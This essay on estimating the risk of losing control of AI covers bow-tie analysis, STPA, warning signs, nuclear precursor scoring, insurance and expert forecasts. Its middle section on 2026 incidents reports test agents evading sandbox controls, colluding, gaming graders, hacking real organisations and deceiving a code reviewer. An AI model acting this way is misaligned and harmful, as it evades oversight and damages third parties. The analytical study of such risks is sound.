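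Users can also include broader arguments that don't depend on Carlsmith's steps, such as the way humans came to dominate less intelligent species, and choose how much weight each argument gets. For example, if someone gives Carlsmith's 5% three times the weight of a 25% estimate from a broader argument, the weighted average is 10%. Nobody can check either the 25% or the weights, so the combined figure is no better supported than a direct guess.

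The model's designers mainly hope that it will help people with opposing views talk to each other. They describe a dispute over decommissioning oil platforms off the Californian coast, in which a similar model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan. But engineers know a lot about oil platforms, while most of the disagreement about AI concerns future systems that nobody can examine yet. A model can show where two people disagree without giving either a reason to change their mind.

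### A bow-tie with a result of 12.8%

A preprint posted in June 2026 gives a much more precise figure: a 12.8% probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. It uses a bow-tie analysis, a diagram with the feared event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and safety barriers along each path connecting them.

The preprint lists six causes, including self-improving AI, deceptive AI and failed shutdown mechanisms. The probability of each path is the chance that the cause arises multiplied by the chance that every barrier fails. For deceptive AI, the most likely values are

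20% × 60% × 50% × 45% = 2.7%.

The barriers here are training the system to accept correction, monitoring it, and using better alignment techniques. The six paths add up to 12.4%, and the simulation gives a slightly higher figure because some ranges extend further upwards than downwards.

The inputs come from surveys, earlier reports and online discussions, but few of those sources contain the numbers that the preprint uses. Its appendix repeatedly labels a value "inferred" and gives no direct quotation for it. The 18% chance that AI systems start seeking power comes from a survey with a median extinction risk of 5%. The failure rate for keeping an AI system in an isolated environment rests partly on role-playing games in which one person, playing the AI, tried to talk another into letting it out. The appendix also cites Carlsmith for a 65% rate of resistance to shutdown, but his 65% figures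 are the probability that the systems are feasible and the probability that they do $1 trillion of damage.

The interval is narrow because the preprint assumes that all the errors are independent. With more than 20 uncertain inputs, high and low draws mostly cancel out. When the preprint sets only the starting probabilities of the six causes to their lowest or highest values, the result ranges from 8.2% to 17.9%, far outside the 90% interval.

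The barriers are also unlikely to fail independently. An AI system that can deceive its monitors might well have deceived its trainers too. If the barrier failures on each path overlapped as much as their separate rates allow, the most likely values would give 38% instead of 12.4%. That is an extreme case, but the same failure rates can produce either figure, so the model doesn't support an interval three percentage points wide.

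In one of the six paths, which accounts for about a fifth of the total, people turn an aligned AI system into a weapon. Most definitions would count that as misuse, not loss of control.

The severity estimate contains a more basic error. The preprint gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale if control is lost, but the formula has already multiplied the score by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the same table gives about 14, which is above the scale's maximum because the formula adds up six consequences that can happen together. The low score is therefore no evidence for the preprint's conclusion that society could limit the damage in most scenarios.

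The preprint says its result agrees with expert estimates. This is weak support, since its inputs came from some of the same experts. The 12.8% figure is no more reliable than the roughest guesses used to calculate it. The diagram may still help someone look for missing barriers, and because the preprint publishes its inputs and formulas, readers can check the calculation and find these faults.

### Leaving out the total

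Murray and colleagues chose a more qualitative approach for loss of control than for cyberattacks because loss of control has no baseline. Specialists also can't compare the steps with familiar cases, as a cybersecurity expert can when judging a break-in. SaferAI could still write out scenarios and look for points where people could intervene. The qualitative approach seems right, since numbers in the same format as the cyberattack estimates would look equally well supported despite having less evidence behind them.

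System-theoretic process analysis is a more developed alternative. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, created it because she thought many accidents in complex systems happen without any part breaking. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what. For each control action, they ask whether it would be dangerous to take it, not to take it, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too early or too late. Finally, they look for reasons each dangerous case might happen.

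Suppose an AI agent maintains a bank's software and an engineer has to approve its changes. She might approve a dangerous change, such as one that gives the agent access to its own activity logs, because she relies on a summary written by another copy of the same model or because she has 400 requests to review that day. All the components are working as designed, so a fault tree built from component failures could miss the problem. The bank could require a second person to approve any change to the agent's permissions, and it would not need to estimate the probability of the accident to do so.

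In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a published plan for keeping an AI agent under control and found that it could identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. STPA works best on a definite system with known controllers. It is harder to apply to a gradual, worldwide shift of power to AI systems, where nobody is in charge of the whole. A developer also can't use it to work out which of 50 hazards is the most likely.

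In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, classifies loss of control by how severe the harm is and how long it lasts. "Deviation" covers limited failures, "bounded" loss of control is serious but people could in principle still contain it, and "strict" loss of control is permanent. These distinctions would prevent some needless arguments, because someone who expects an expensive failure next year may not disagree with someone who doubts that humanity will ever lose power for good.

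Apollo also describes a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have the means to cause one of the two worse degrees of loss of control and lack only a trigger, such as a malfunction or an unwanted goal. Nobody knows how to predict the trigger, but a company can check where it uses an AI system, which tools the system has and what it may do without permission. Limiting these uses, tools and permissions reduces the possible harm, however likely a trigger is. But the same access often makes the system useful, so a company still needs some idea of the risk to decide how much usefulness to give up.

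Developers and governments can also agree in advance on warning signs, as intelligence agencies do when they watch for preparations for war. For loss of control, the signs might include an AI system copying itself to outside computers, acquiring money without permission or disabling its monitoring. Each sign needs someone to watch for it and an agreed response.

People can use a warning sign even if they disagree about the total risk of loss of control. Suppose they agree that the sign would appear in 80% of the cases that are heading for loss of control and in 20% of the others. Seeing it multiplies the odds of loss of control by four. Someone who started at 1% should move to about 4%, and someone who started at 10% should move to about 31%. Both now have more reason to act.

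These calculations assume that a dangerous system would not hide the sign. If the system hid it three-quarters of the time, the sign would appear in 20% of dangerous cases, the same rate as in harmless ones, so its presence or absence would not be evidence either way. The most useful signs are therefore ones that an AI system can't easily hide, such as unexplained use of computing power that shows up in records it can't change.

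## What can recorded incidents and near misses add?

In 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests broke into the computers of real organisations. No catastrophe followed, so these cases are at most precursors to one. Nuclear regulators have a method for estimating probabilities from precursors, which might work for AI if its requirements can be met.

### How the NRC scores a near miss

In 1978, Lewis and colleagues recommended that the NRC analyse precursors with the methods of WASH-1400. The official inquiry into Three Mile Island made a similar request, and the NRC set up a programme that still runs. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure. Plant operators have to report certain failures and shutdowns. An analyst takes one of these events as given, enters it into a model of the plant where it happened, and calculates the chance that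 the remaining defences would also have failed and the core would have been damaged.

Suppose the pipe in the earlier event tree example really breaks and the emergency cooling works. The core would have melted if the power (0.2% chance) or the pumps (1% chance) had failed, so the event scores about 1.2%.

The NRC also scores faults that had no consequences. Suppose inspectors discover that the pumps would not have worked at any time in the past three months. The chance of a pipe break in that period was 1 in 4,000, and a break without the pumps would have melted the core, so that is roughly the fault's score. The NRC calls an event or fault a precursor if it scores at least 1 in 1,000,000, and a "significant" precursor if it scores at least 1 in 1,000.

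According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), operators filed 165 reports in 2024. Analysts set aside 141 of them at the first reading and recorded only ten precursors for the year. Two of the 74 precursors in the decade to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so a simple count of near misses is a poor measure of danger. The count can still show where a weakness is growing. Failures of emergency diesel generators produced 16 precursors in three years, equaling the record, although no accident drew attention to them.

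The NRC's list of significant precursors also allows a rough test of the method. The scores add up to the number of meltdowns these events should have produced on average.

| Period | Significant precursors | Sum of scores | Actual meltdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1973 to March 1979 | 28 | 0.91 | 1 |
| April 1979 to July 2024 | 21 | 0.11 | 0 |

The list excludes the one meltdown, Three Mile Island. WASH-1400 implied an expected total of only about 0.02 meltdowns by then, and the near misses alone suggest a total about 45 times higher.

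More than three-quarters of the 0.91 comes from two events. The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry scores 40%, and a 1978 instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant scores 30%. Anyone who had scored the fire at the time would have had reason to doubt WASH-1400 four years before Three Mile Island. But the NRC began scoring only after that accident. The 40% must also depend heavily on how likely the staff were to find another way to cool the reactor, as they did. And one meltdown is a very small sample for testing the method.

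The score covers only the routes to a meltdown that are in the plant model. Most of the NRC's models still leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those separately.

### What the agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on hacking tasks, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got round the controls that should have kept them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. An independent investigation by METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had been exchanging messages. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington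 Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the right answers by cheating, but they carried on because they wrongly believed the grading software would also check how they got those answers.

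OpenAI staff had seen parts of this weeks earlier. One team noticed the agents' messages in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced it to the same activity but decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. It now calls the incident a "warning shot".

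Anthropic began to check its own records two days after OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July. A law firm's commentary, Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, reports that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs, across three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment, which left the models connected to the internet.

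The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately connected its agents to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise run 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to win over the reviewer. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

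### Ten runs out of 122

AISI ran one exercise 122 times and found unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Because the total number of runs is known, we can estimate the share of such runs at 8.2%, with a 95% interval from about 4.5% to 14.4%. If AISI repeated the exercise many times with the same models and settings, the share would probably settle within that range.

The models differed a great deal, however.

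| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

With a different mix of models, AISI could have reported anything from 0% to 21%. The intervals are also valid only if the runs were independent, which they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up. If that overlap made the 122 runs equivalent to only 61 independent ones, the interval for all seven models would widen to about 3.6% to 17.8%.

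These figures don't show how often agents would behave this way in an ordinary company. AISI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and chose a hard task. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made it appear that the agent could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. Some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the error doesn't fully explain the behavior.

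Anthropic's review shows how much the conditions matter. It found six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, so AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times higher. AISI counted failed attempts as well as successes, and all of its agents had internet access from the start. Anthropic looked for runs in which a model had entered someone else's system, and most of its agents probably never found a way onto the internet.

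If companies ran agents a million times a day, AISI's rate would imply 82,000 runs a day with unsanctioned actions, and Anthropic's about 43. The larger number is not credible, since AISI knows of no clear sign of such behaviour outside testing. Forty-three a day might go unnoticed for a while, but Anthropic's rate also comes from tests without the usual safeguards, so it is no better as a forecast.

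Treating the test results as an upper limit would be a mistake, partly because nobody is sure what the agents believed. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in a letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, Mythos 5 recognised that its plan would be a real attack if the environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. An agent that makes this mistake in a test may behave better when it knows the stakes are real, or it may make the same mistake during real work. Companies are also giving agents more access and harder tasks, some of which will be impossible.

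### From an incident to a catastrophe

The NRC's method depends on the chance that an incident becomes a disaster, which cannot be worked out from even a reliable rate of incidents. If experts put that chance at 1 in 1,000 for each of AISI's ten runs, the scores would add up to 1%, which is alarming for four days of testing. If they put it at 1 in 10 million, the total would be one in a million. The incident reports contain no evidence that would show which estimate is closer to the truth.

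Some of the steps in between can be studied. In AISI's worst case, past attempts to slip malicious code into public projects are evidence of how often a reviewer would have accepted the code. Analysts would then have to estimate how far the code would spread, how long it would go unnoticed, and what the agent would do with the access. A reactor analyst can look up the remaining defences in the plant model, but no such model exists for AI because nobody can list most of its possible failures in advance.

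It is unclear which disaster these incidents were precursors to. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test and would have gained little from doing further damage. Permanent loss of human control would probably require AI systems with more ambitious goals, or at least much longer plans. However, the agents in these tests met all three of Bengio and colleagues' conditions for loss of control to some degree. They could break into real systems, they were inclined to do so for a better score, and people had left them a way to do it.

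The incidents do provide evidence about safeguards, including the ordinary testing on which Carlsmith partly relied. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic says that its checks before release did not reveal misalignment "of this severity". OpenAI's staff had several chances to see what their agents were doing but missed its significance. Anyone who had assumed that testing and monitoring almost always work should now assume a higher failure rate. The incidents don't show how much higher, because nobody has counted the times monitoring worked.

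In AISI's case, a reviewer did his job, an alert worked, and no serious harm followed. But AISI says that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Taking the lack of serious harm as good news would be much like NASA's managers taking comfort from Shuttle flights that came back with eroded seals.

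A more modest version of the NRC's programme could replace catastrophe with a less severe outcome, such as an agent keeping control of outside computers for a week without anyone noticing. Security specialists know enough about intrusions to score how close an incident came to that outcome. The total score would show whether near misses were getting worse and which safeguard was contributing most to stopping them, but it would not be the probability of a catastrophe.

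### Who reports, and out of how many

Such a programme would need fairly complete reports, and so far nobody has them. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, and the company found it three months later only because a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, two of the three organisations said they had not noticed the intrusion, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The jump in known cases in July therefore partly reflects when companies searched their records, and a developer that never searches will appear to have had no incidents.

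According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Its proposal resembles the NRC's system, except that nuclear operators must report incidents and the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* puts every precursor in a public database.

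Public databases of AI incidents cover much more than agents under test. In *Understanding AI risk* (2026), Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, compared four databases of incidents and lawsuits. The number of recorded cases grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, depending on the database, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Eling warns against treating these figures as actuarial estimates of loss, because the growth also reflects wider use of AI, more reporting of incidents, and changes in what the databases cover.

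Suppose a database records 100 incidents one year and 150 the next. Over the same period, AI use grows by 25%, and the share of incidents that get reported rises from 10% to 12%. Since 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5, greater use and better reporting account for the whole increase, and the risk of harm per use has not changed. If use had grown by 50% instead, with the same change in reporting, the risk per use would have fallen by a sixth. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs to know how much people used AI, and hardly anyone publishes that. Nuclear regulators can calculate rates because they know how many reactors are running.

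The content of the databases has similar problems. In the OECD's data, Eling found a lack of accountability in 95.5% of incidents, so that label can't help an insurer tell a careful company from a careless one. He also found that physical harm was more than twice as common in incidents where no human was overseeing the system. This is worth following up, but a driverless car and a chatbot differ in many ways besides oversight, so the comparison doesn't show that adding a supervisor would halve the harm.

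Most recorded incidents are also the wrong kind for estimating the risk of catastrophe. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which examined incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings, found that misinformation dominated the incidents and intellectual property dominated the lawsuits. Thousands of false answers and copyright claims could support a good estimate of how many will occur next year, but they contain almost no information about the risk of an attack on a power grid.

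### What insurers will and won't cover

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so their behaviour is a partial test of whether the records are good enough. RAND found that some insurers exclude AI from their policies, some add clauses that change the cover, and some explicitly cover AI losses. Others don't mention AI, which leaves it unclear whether an ordinary policy would pay for such losses.

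The last group appears to be by far the largest. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is "silent" in this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story from October 2026. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) cites a report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company that gives the same share and calls the risk largely unpriced. That company sells AI insurance, and some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown. But if Aon is even roughly right, the amount of AI risk that insurers carry is little evidence that they can estimate it.

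Insurance that explicitly covers AI is limited. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, sells a policy that pays up to $50 million for errors by AI models. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, told the Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering another for AI agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objects that exclusions will cause more disputes and says it will advise clients to buy cover elsewhere.

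Insurers price some of the specialist policies by running an AI system through simulated cases and counting its errors. For a defined task, this is a reasonable substitute for a claims record because the insurer can run thousands of cases that resemble the real work. Eling likewise thinks that operational errors with clear causes and limited losses are insurable, along with some AI-enabled cyber incidents. He recommends low limits, narrow cover and prices based on scenarios. He thinks past data are too thin for the extreme cases, and adds that many organisations depend on the same few models, a problem that better data would not remove.

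Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million because of an AI failure. It should expect to pay $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, its payouts will exceed $200 million in fewer than one year in 500. But suppose all the companies use the same model, and it fails for all of them at once. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a hundred. A limit of $50 million per policy would not help, because each claim is only $10 million. The insurer would need a cap on total payouts across all policies, or a list of which customers rely on which model. RAND identifies five mechanisms by which AI could cause such accumulated losses across different types of insurance.

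The lack of billion-dollar cover may therefore have causes other than poor data. An insurer that knew the 1% exactly might still refuse a risk that could bankrupt it. The law is also unsettled, since courts may not give AI developers the liability protection that American websites have had for their users' posts. Some people in the industry want the government to guarantee payment of the largest claims, as Congress was considering for nuclear plants in 1957.

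The unknown frequency of AI catastrophes is still a large part of the problem. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, which is 2,000 times the limit of Munich Re's policy. To cover the expected loss, premiums would have to total $1 billion a year if one happens once a century, and $10 million a year if one happens once in 10,000 years. An insurer can't determine from any incident database which of these premiums to charge.

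## Should the answer be a single probability?

An insurer needs a single probability to set a premium, however weak the evidence. A government deciding whether to restrict AI could try to do without one, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that it should when the risk is human extinction. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions. But they argue that a government that limits people's freedom, for example by stopping developers from releasing models that anyone can download, owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't provide one unless the forecaster can say how they arrived at it.

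### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are only three ways to defend a probability to a sceptic. One is induction from past cases, which they reject here because extinction caused by AI has no suitable reference class.

A single probability can also be deduced from a theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel inside one of six busts, and everything else about the man's behaviour is predictable. Nobody has a theory like that for AI. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but this assumption is shaky and has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

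The remaining basis for a probability is subjective judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on the organisers' graph. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' written reasons were mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

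Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions is little reason to trust their estimates of tiny risks, because exaggerating such risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better score.

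Much of that number comes from the set-up. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, and only the 1,000 or so with true probabilities below 1% would matter. Exaggeration is therefore detectable in principle. But no forecaster has a long record on catastrophes that resemble extinction by AI, so the conclusion still holds for that event.

They also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring can also push estimates up, because someone torn equally between 0.001% and 10% will do best on average by answering 5%. That answer is a misleading summary of what the forecaster typically thinks, but it is the right figure for calculating an expected loss.

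Policymakers may also misread the numbers. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her estimate of doom was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousandth of that.

### Can a decision-maker do without one?

A common reply is that every decision implies some probability. Suppose a company about to release an AI system could spend $50 million on a safeguard that would remove the risk of the system causing a $1 trillion catastrophe in its first year. If the company cares only about expected cost, the safeguard is worth buying when the risk is above 1 in 20,000. A company that refuses is acting as if the risk were lower, even if nobody there has written down a probability.

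This is a good argument against refusing to think about likelihood at all. Narayanan and Kapoor make some judgements about likelihood themselves. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development partly because they think these would probably increase the risk. A commenter on the essay asked how they could be so confident about that if forecasts are unreliable, and why policies should not also have to work if the risk is high.

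But the reply doesn't show that anyone needs a precise estimate. The company's choice shows only whether it thinks the risk is above or below 1 in 20,000. A government may also reject a measure as unfair or illiberal, whatever the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor are also wary of the arithmetic, because with billions of lives at stake, even an unfounded 1% estimate can seem to justify drastic measures.

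Another reader pointed out a problem for both sides, which is that policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk, and a single probability of doom doesn't show that. If the safeguard removed only a tenth of the risk, the company should buy it only if the risk were above 1 in 2,000. Analysts can at least estimate the danger from asteroids if nobody intervenes, but there is no clear equivalent for AI because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development.

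Another way to defend subjective estimates is to score them against outcomes when these become known. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for AI milestones and economic effects, as long as the question is precise enough to settle. Many steps in a cyberattack model would also qualify, so their critique is much weaker there. For extinction, the scores would have to come from other questions, and it is disputed whether skill on those questions carries over.

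### When the argument behind the number is wrong

A forecaster with a detailed model still has to allow for the possibility that the model is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full calculation is

total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

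Suppose the AI company's model puts the risk of the $1 trillion catastrophe at one in a million. Reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the model has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1% if it did. Then

total risk = 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times the model's figure, and it is enough to make the $50 million safeguard worth buying. About 99% of the total comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the original model would hardly change it.

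A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many errors never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes, though most were rounding or copying errors.

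"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk estimate into errors of theory, model and calculation. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. An AI risk model could fail in a similar way if it left out a route to harm, even if every probability in it were accurate.

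Long arguments have more places to go wrong. One analysis of an American particle collider used about 30 steps to put the chance of it destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times that bound. The collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument ignored survivorship bias in the record.

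Physicists have given even smaller figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on catastrophic risks. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance that the reasoning behind such a figure was wrong, and a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster in that case, the total risk would still be about 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times 10⁻⁴⁰.

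Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, in general, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but a one-in-a-million estimate can rise much further than it can fall. Most published estimates of catastrophe from AI are higher than that. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Carlsmith's argument for a 5% risk is flawed. If the risk in that case is 1%, the total falls to 4.2%, and if it is 20%, the total rises to 8%. Correcting for possible flaws therefore matters most for claims that an AI system is extremely safe.

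Another worry is that the argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. An AI company can't use this answer, because there are plausible ways for a powerful system to cause a catastrophe.

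A second, independent argument can reduce the correction. If the company had another such safety argument, also with a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 10,000. If the risk in that case were still 1%, the total would fall to about two in a million. But two AI risk models that rely on the same benchmarks and the same few experts are far from independent. The risk if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate, because the model that might have been used to estimate it is itself flawed.

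### A die with three unseen sides

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, wants analysts to show how much they don't know instead of folding it into a probability. His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

You know one side has a star, so the evidence supports a star on 1/6 of rolls. Lohn calls this the "belief" in a star, a technical term. Two sides definitely have no star, which leaves four that could, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. If you assume the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

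That 1/3 depends on an assumption about the sides nobody has looked at. If each of those sides had an even chance of having a star, the probability would be 42%, and Laplace's rule would make it 37%. The belief of 1/6 and the plausibility of 4/6 stay the same because they depend only on what you have seen.

Lohn splits an expert's confidence about a catastrophe into evidence that it will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance, which add up to 100%. Belief is the first share, and plausibility is the first share plus ignorance. He gets a probability by leaving out the ignorance and dividing the evidence that the catastrophe will happen by the total evidence on both sides.

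Two experts can both say 25% and mean different things. The first assigns 25% of her confidence to catastrophe, 75% to no catastrophe and none to ignorance, so her belief and plausibility are both 25%. The second assigns 0.1% to catastrophe, 0.3% to no catastrophe and 99.6% to ignorance. His probability is also 25%, because 0.1 is a quarter of 0.4, but his belief is 0.1% and his plausibility is 99.7%. A policymaker might commission research after hearing from the second expert, but has less reason to after hearing from the first, who claims to know everything relevant already.

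The second expert's 25% is also fragile. If he split his ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, his probability would be about 50%.

Lohn applies the same method to the 250-fold gap between the sceptics and the worried group in the 2023 study. Both groups could have a belief of 0.05% in catastrophe, yet the sceptics could arrive at 0.1% and the worried group at 25% if the sceptics had much more evidence against it. He doesn't claim this happened, since nobody asked the groups. Their stated reasons suggest that they disagreed about the evidence both for and against catastrophe.

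Lohn proposes also asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. That seems worth doing, because it takes little effort and the answers could show what people are disagreeing about. But he concedes that these are still attempts to put numbers on the unknowable, and that people have had less practice giving them than giving probabilities. Plausibility is especially easy to misuse because it is close to 100% for any event that nobody has evidence against. A high value may therefore reflect a lack of research more than a serious danger.

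### How 15% and 20% can become 32% or 4%

The method can go badly wrong when experts' estimates are combined. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. The result depends on what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%, and on which rule the analyst uses to combine them.

| What the rest means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
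| Evidence against | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against | Logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |

Dempster's and Yager's rules both start by multiplying the experts' weights. If the rest of each expert's weight is evidence against catastrophe, their agreement on catastrophe gets 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and their agreement on no catastrophe gets 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves belief at 3% but raises plausibility to 32%.

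The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because the rule assumes that each has independent evidence against a catastrophe. If they have read the same papers, this counts the same evidence twice. Logarithmic pooling, a form of the geometric averaging described earlier, suits experts who interpret the same evidence differently, and it gives about 17%. Because experts on AI risk mostly rely on the same evidence, logarithmic pooling is usually the safer choice.

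Dempster's rule can give absurd results when experts disagree sharply. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that it is concussion. Each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. The rule discards everything they disagree about, leaving a 100% probability that the patient has a tumour. Yager's rule would assign almost everything to ignorance, which is less dangerous but does little to help diagnose the patient.

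### Ranges, and how to act on them

An analyst can also keep a set of probabilities without picking one. Suppose the company's reviewers agree only that the chance of a flaw in its model and the risk given a flaw are each between 0.1% and 10%. The total risk is then between two in a million and 1 in 100, and the expected loss is between $2 million and $10 billion.

Sometimes a range this wide is enough to make a decision. If the safeguard cost $1 million, every probability in the set would justify buying it. If it cost $20 billion, none would. At $50 million the answer depends on the probability, so the company needs another rule for deciding.

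A cautious rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Without the safeguard, the company faces an expected loss of up to $10 billion, so under this rule it should spend the $50 million. Another rule is to minimise regret. Buying the safeguard wastes $48 million if the risk is at the bottom of the range, while refusing costs an extra $9.95 billion if it is at the top, so the company should again buy. A more permissive rule allows any choice that is best for at least one probability in the set. Both choices qualify here, so the company would have to decide on other grounds.

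The cautious rule gives great power to whoever sets the top of the range. If one pessimistic reviewer persuaded the others to raise the top to 50%, the rule would support spending almost $500 billion. Very wide ranges also make it hard to learn from evidence. A warning sign would raise both ends of a range of 1% to 10%, but someone who started with every probability from 0 to 100% would still have that range afterward.

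### Tenfold bands

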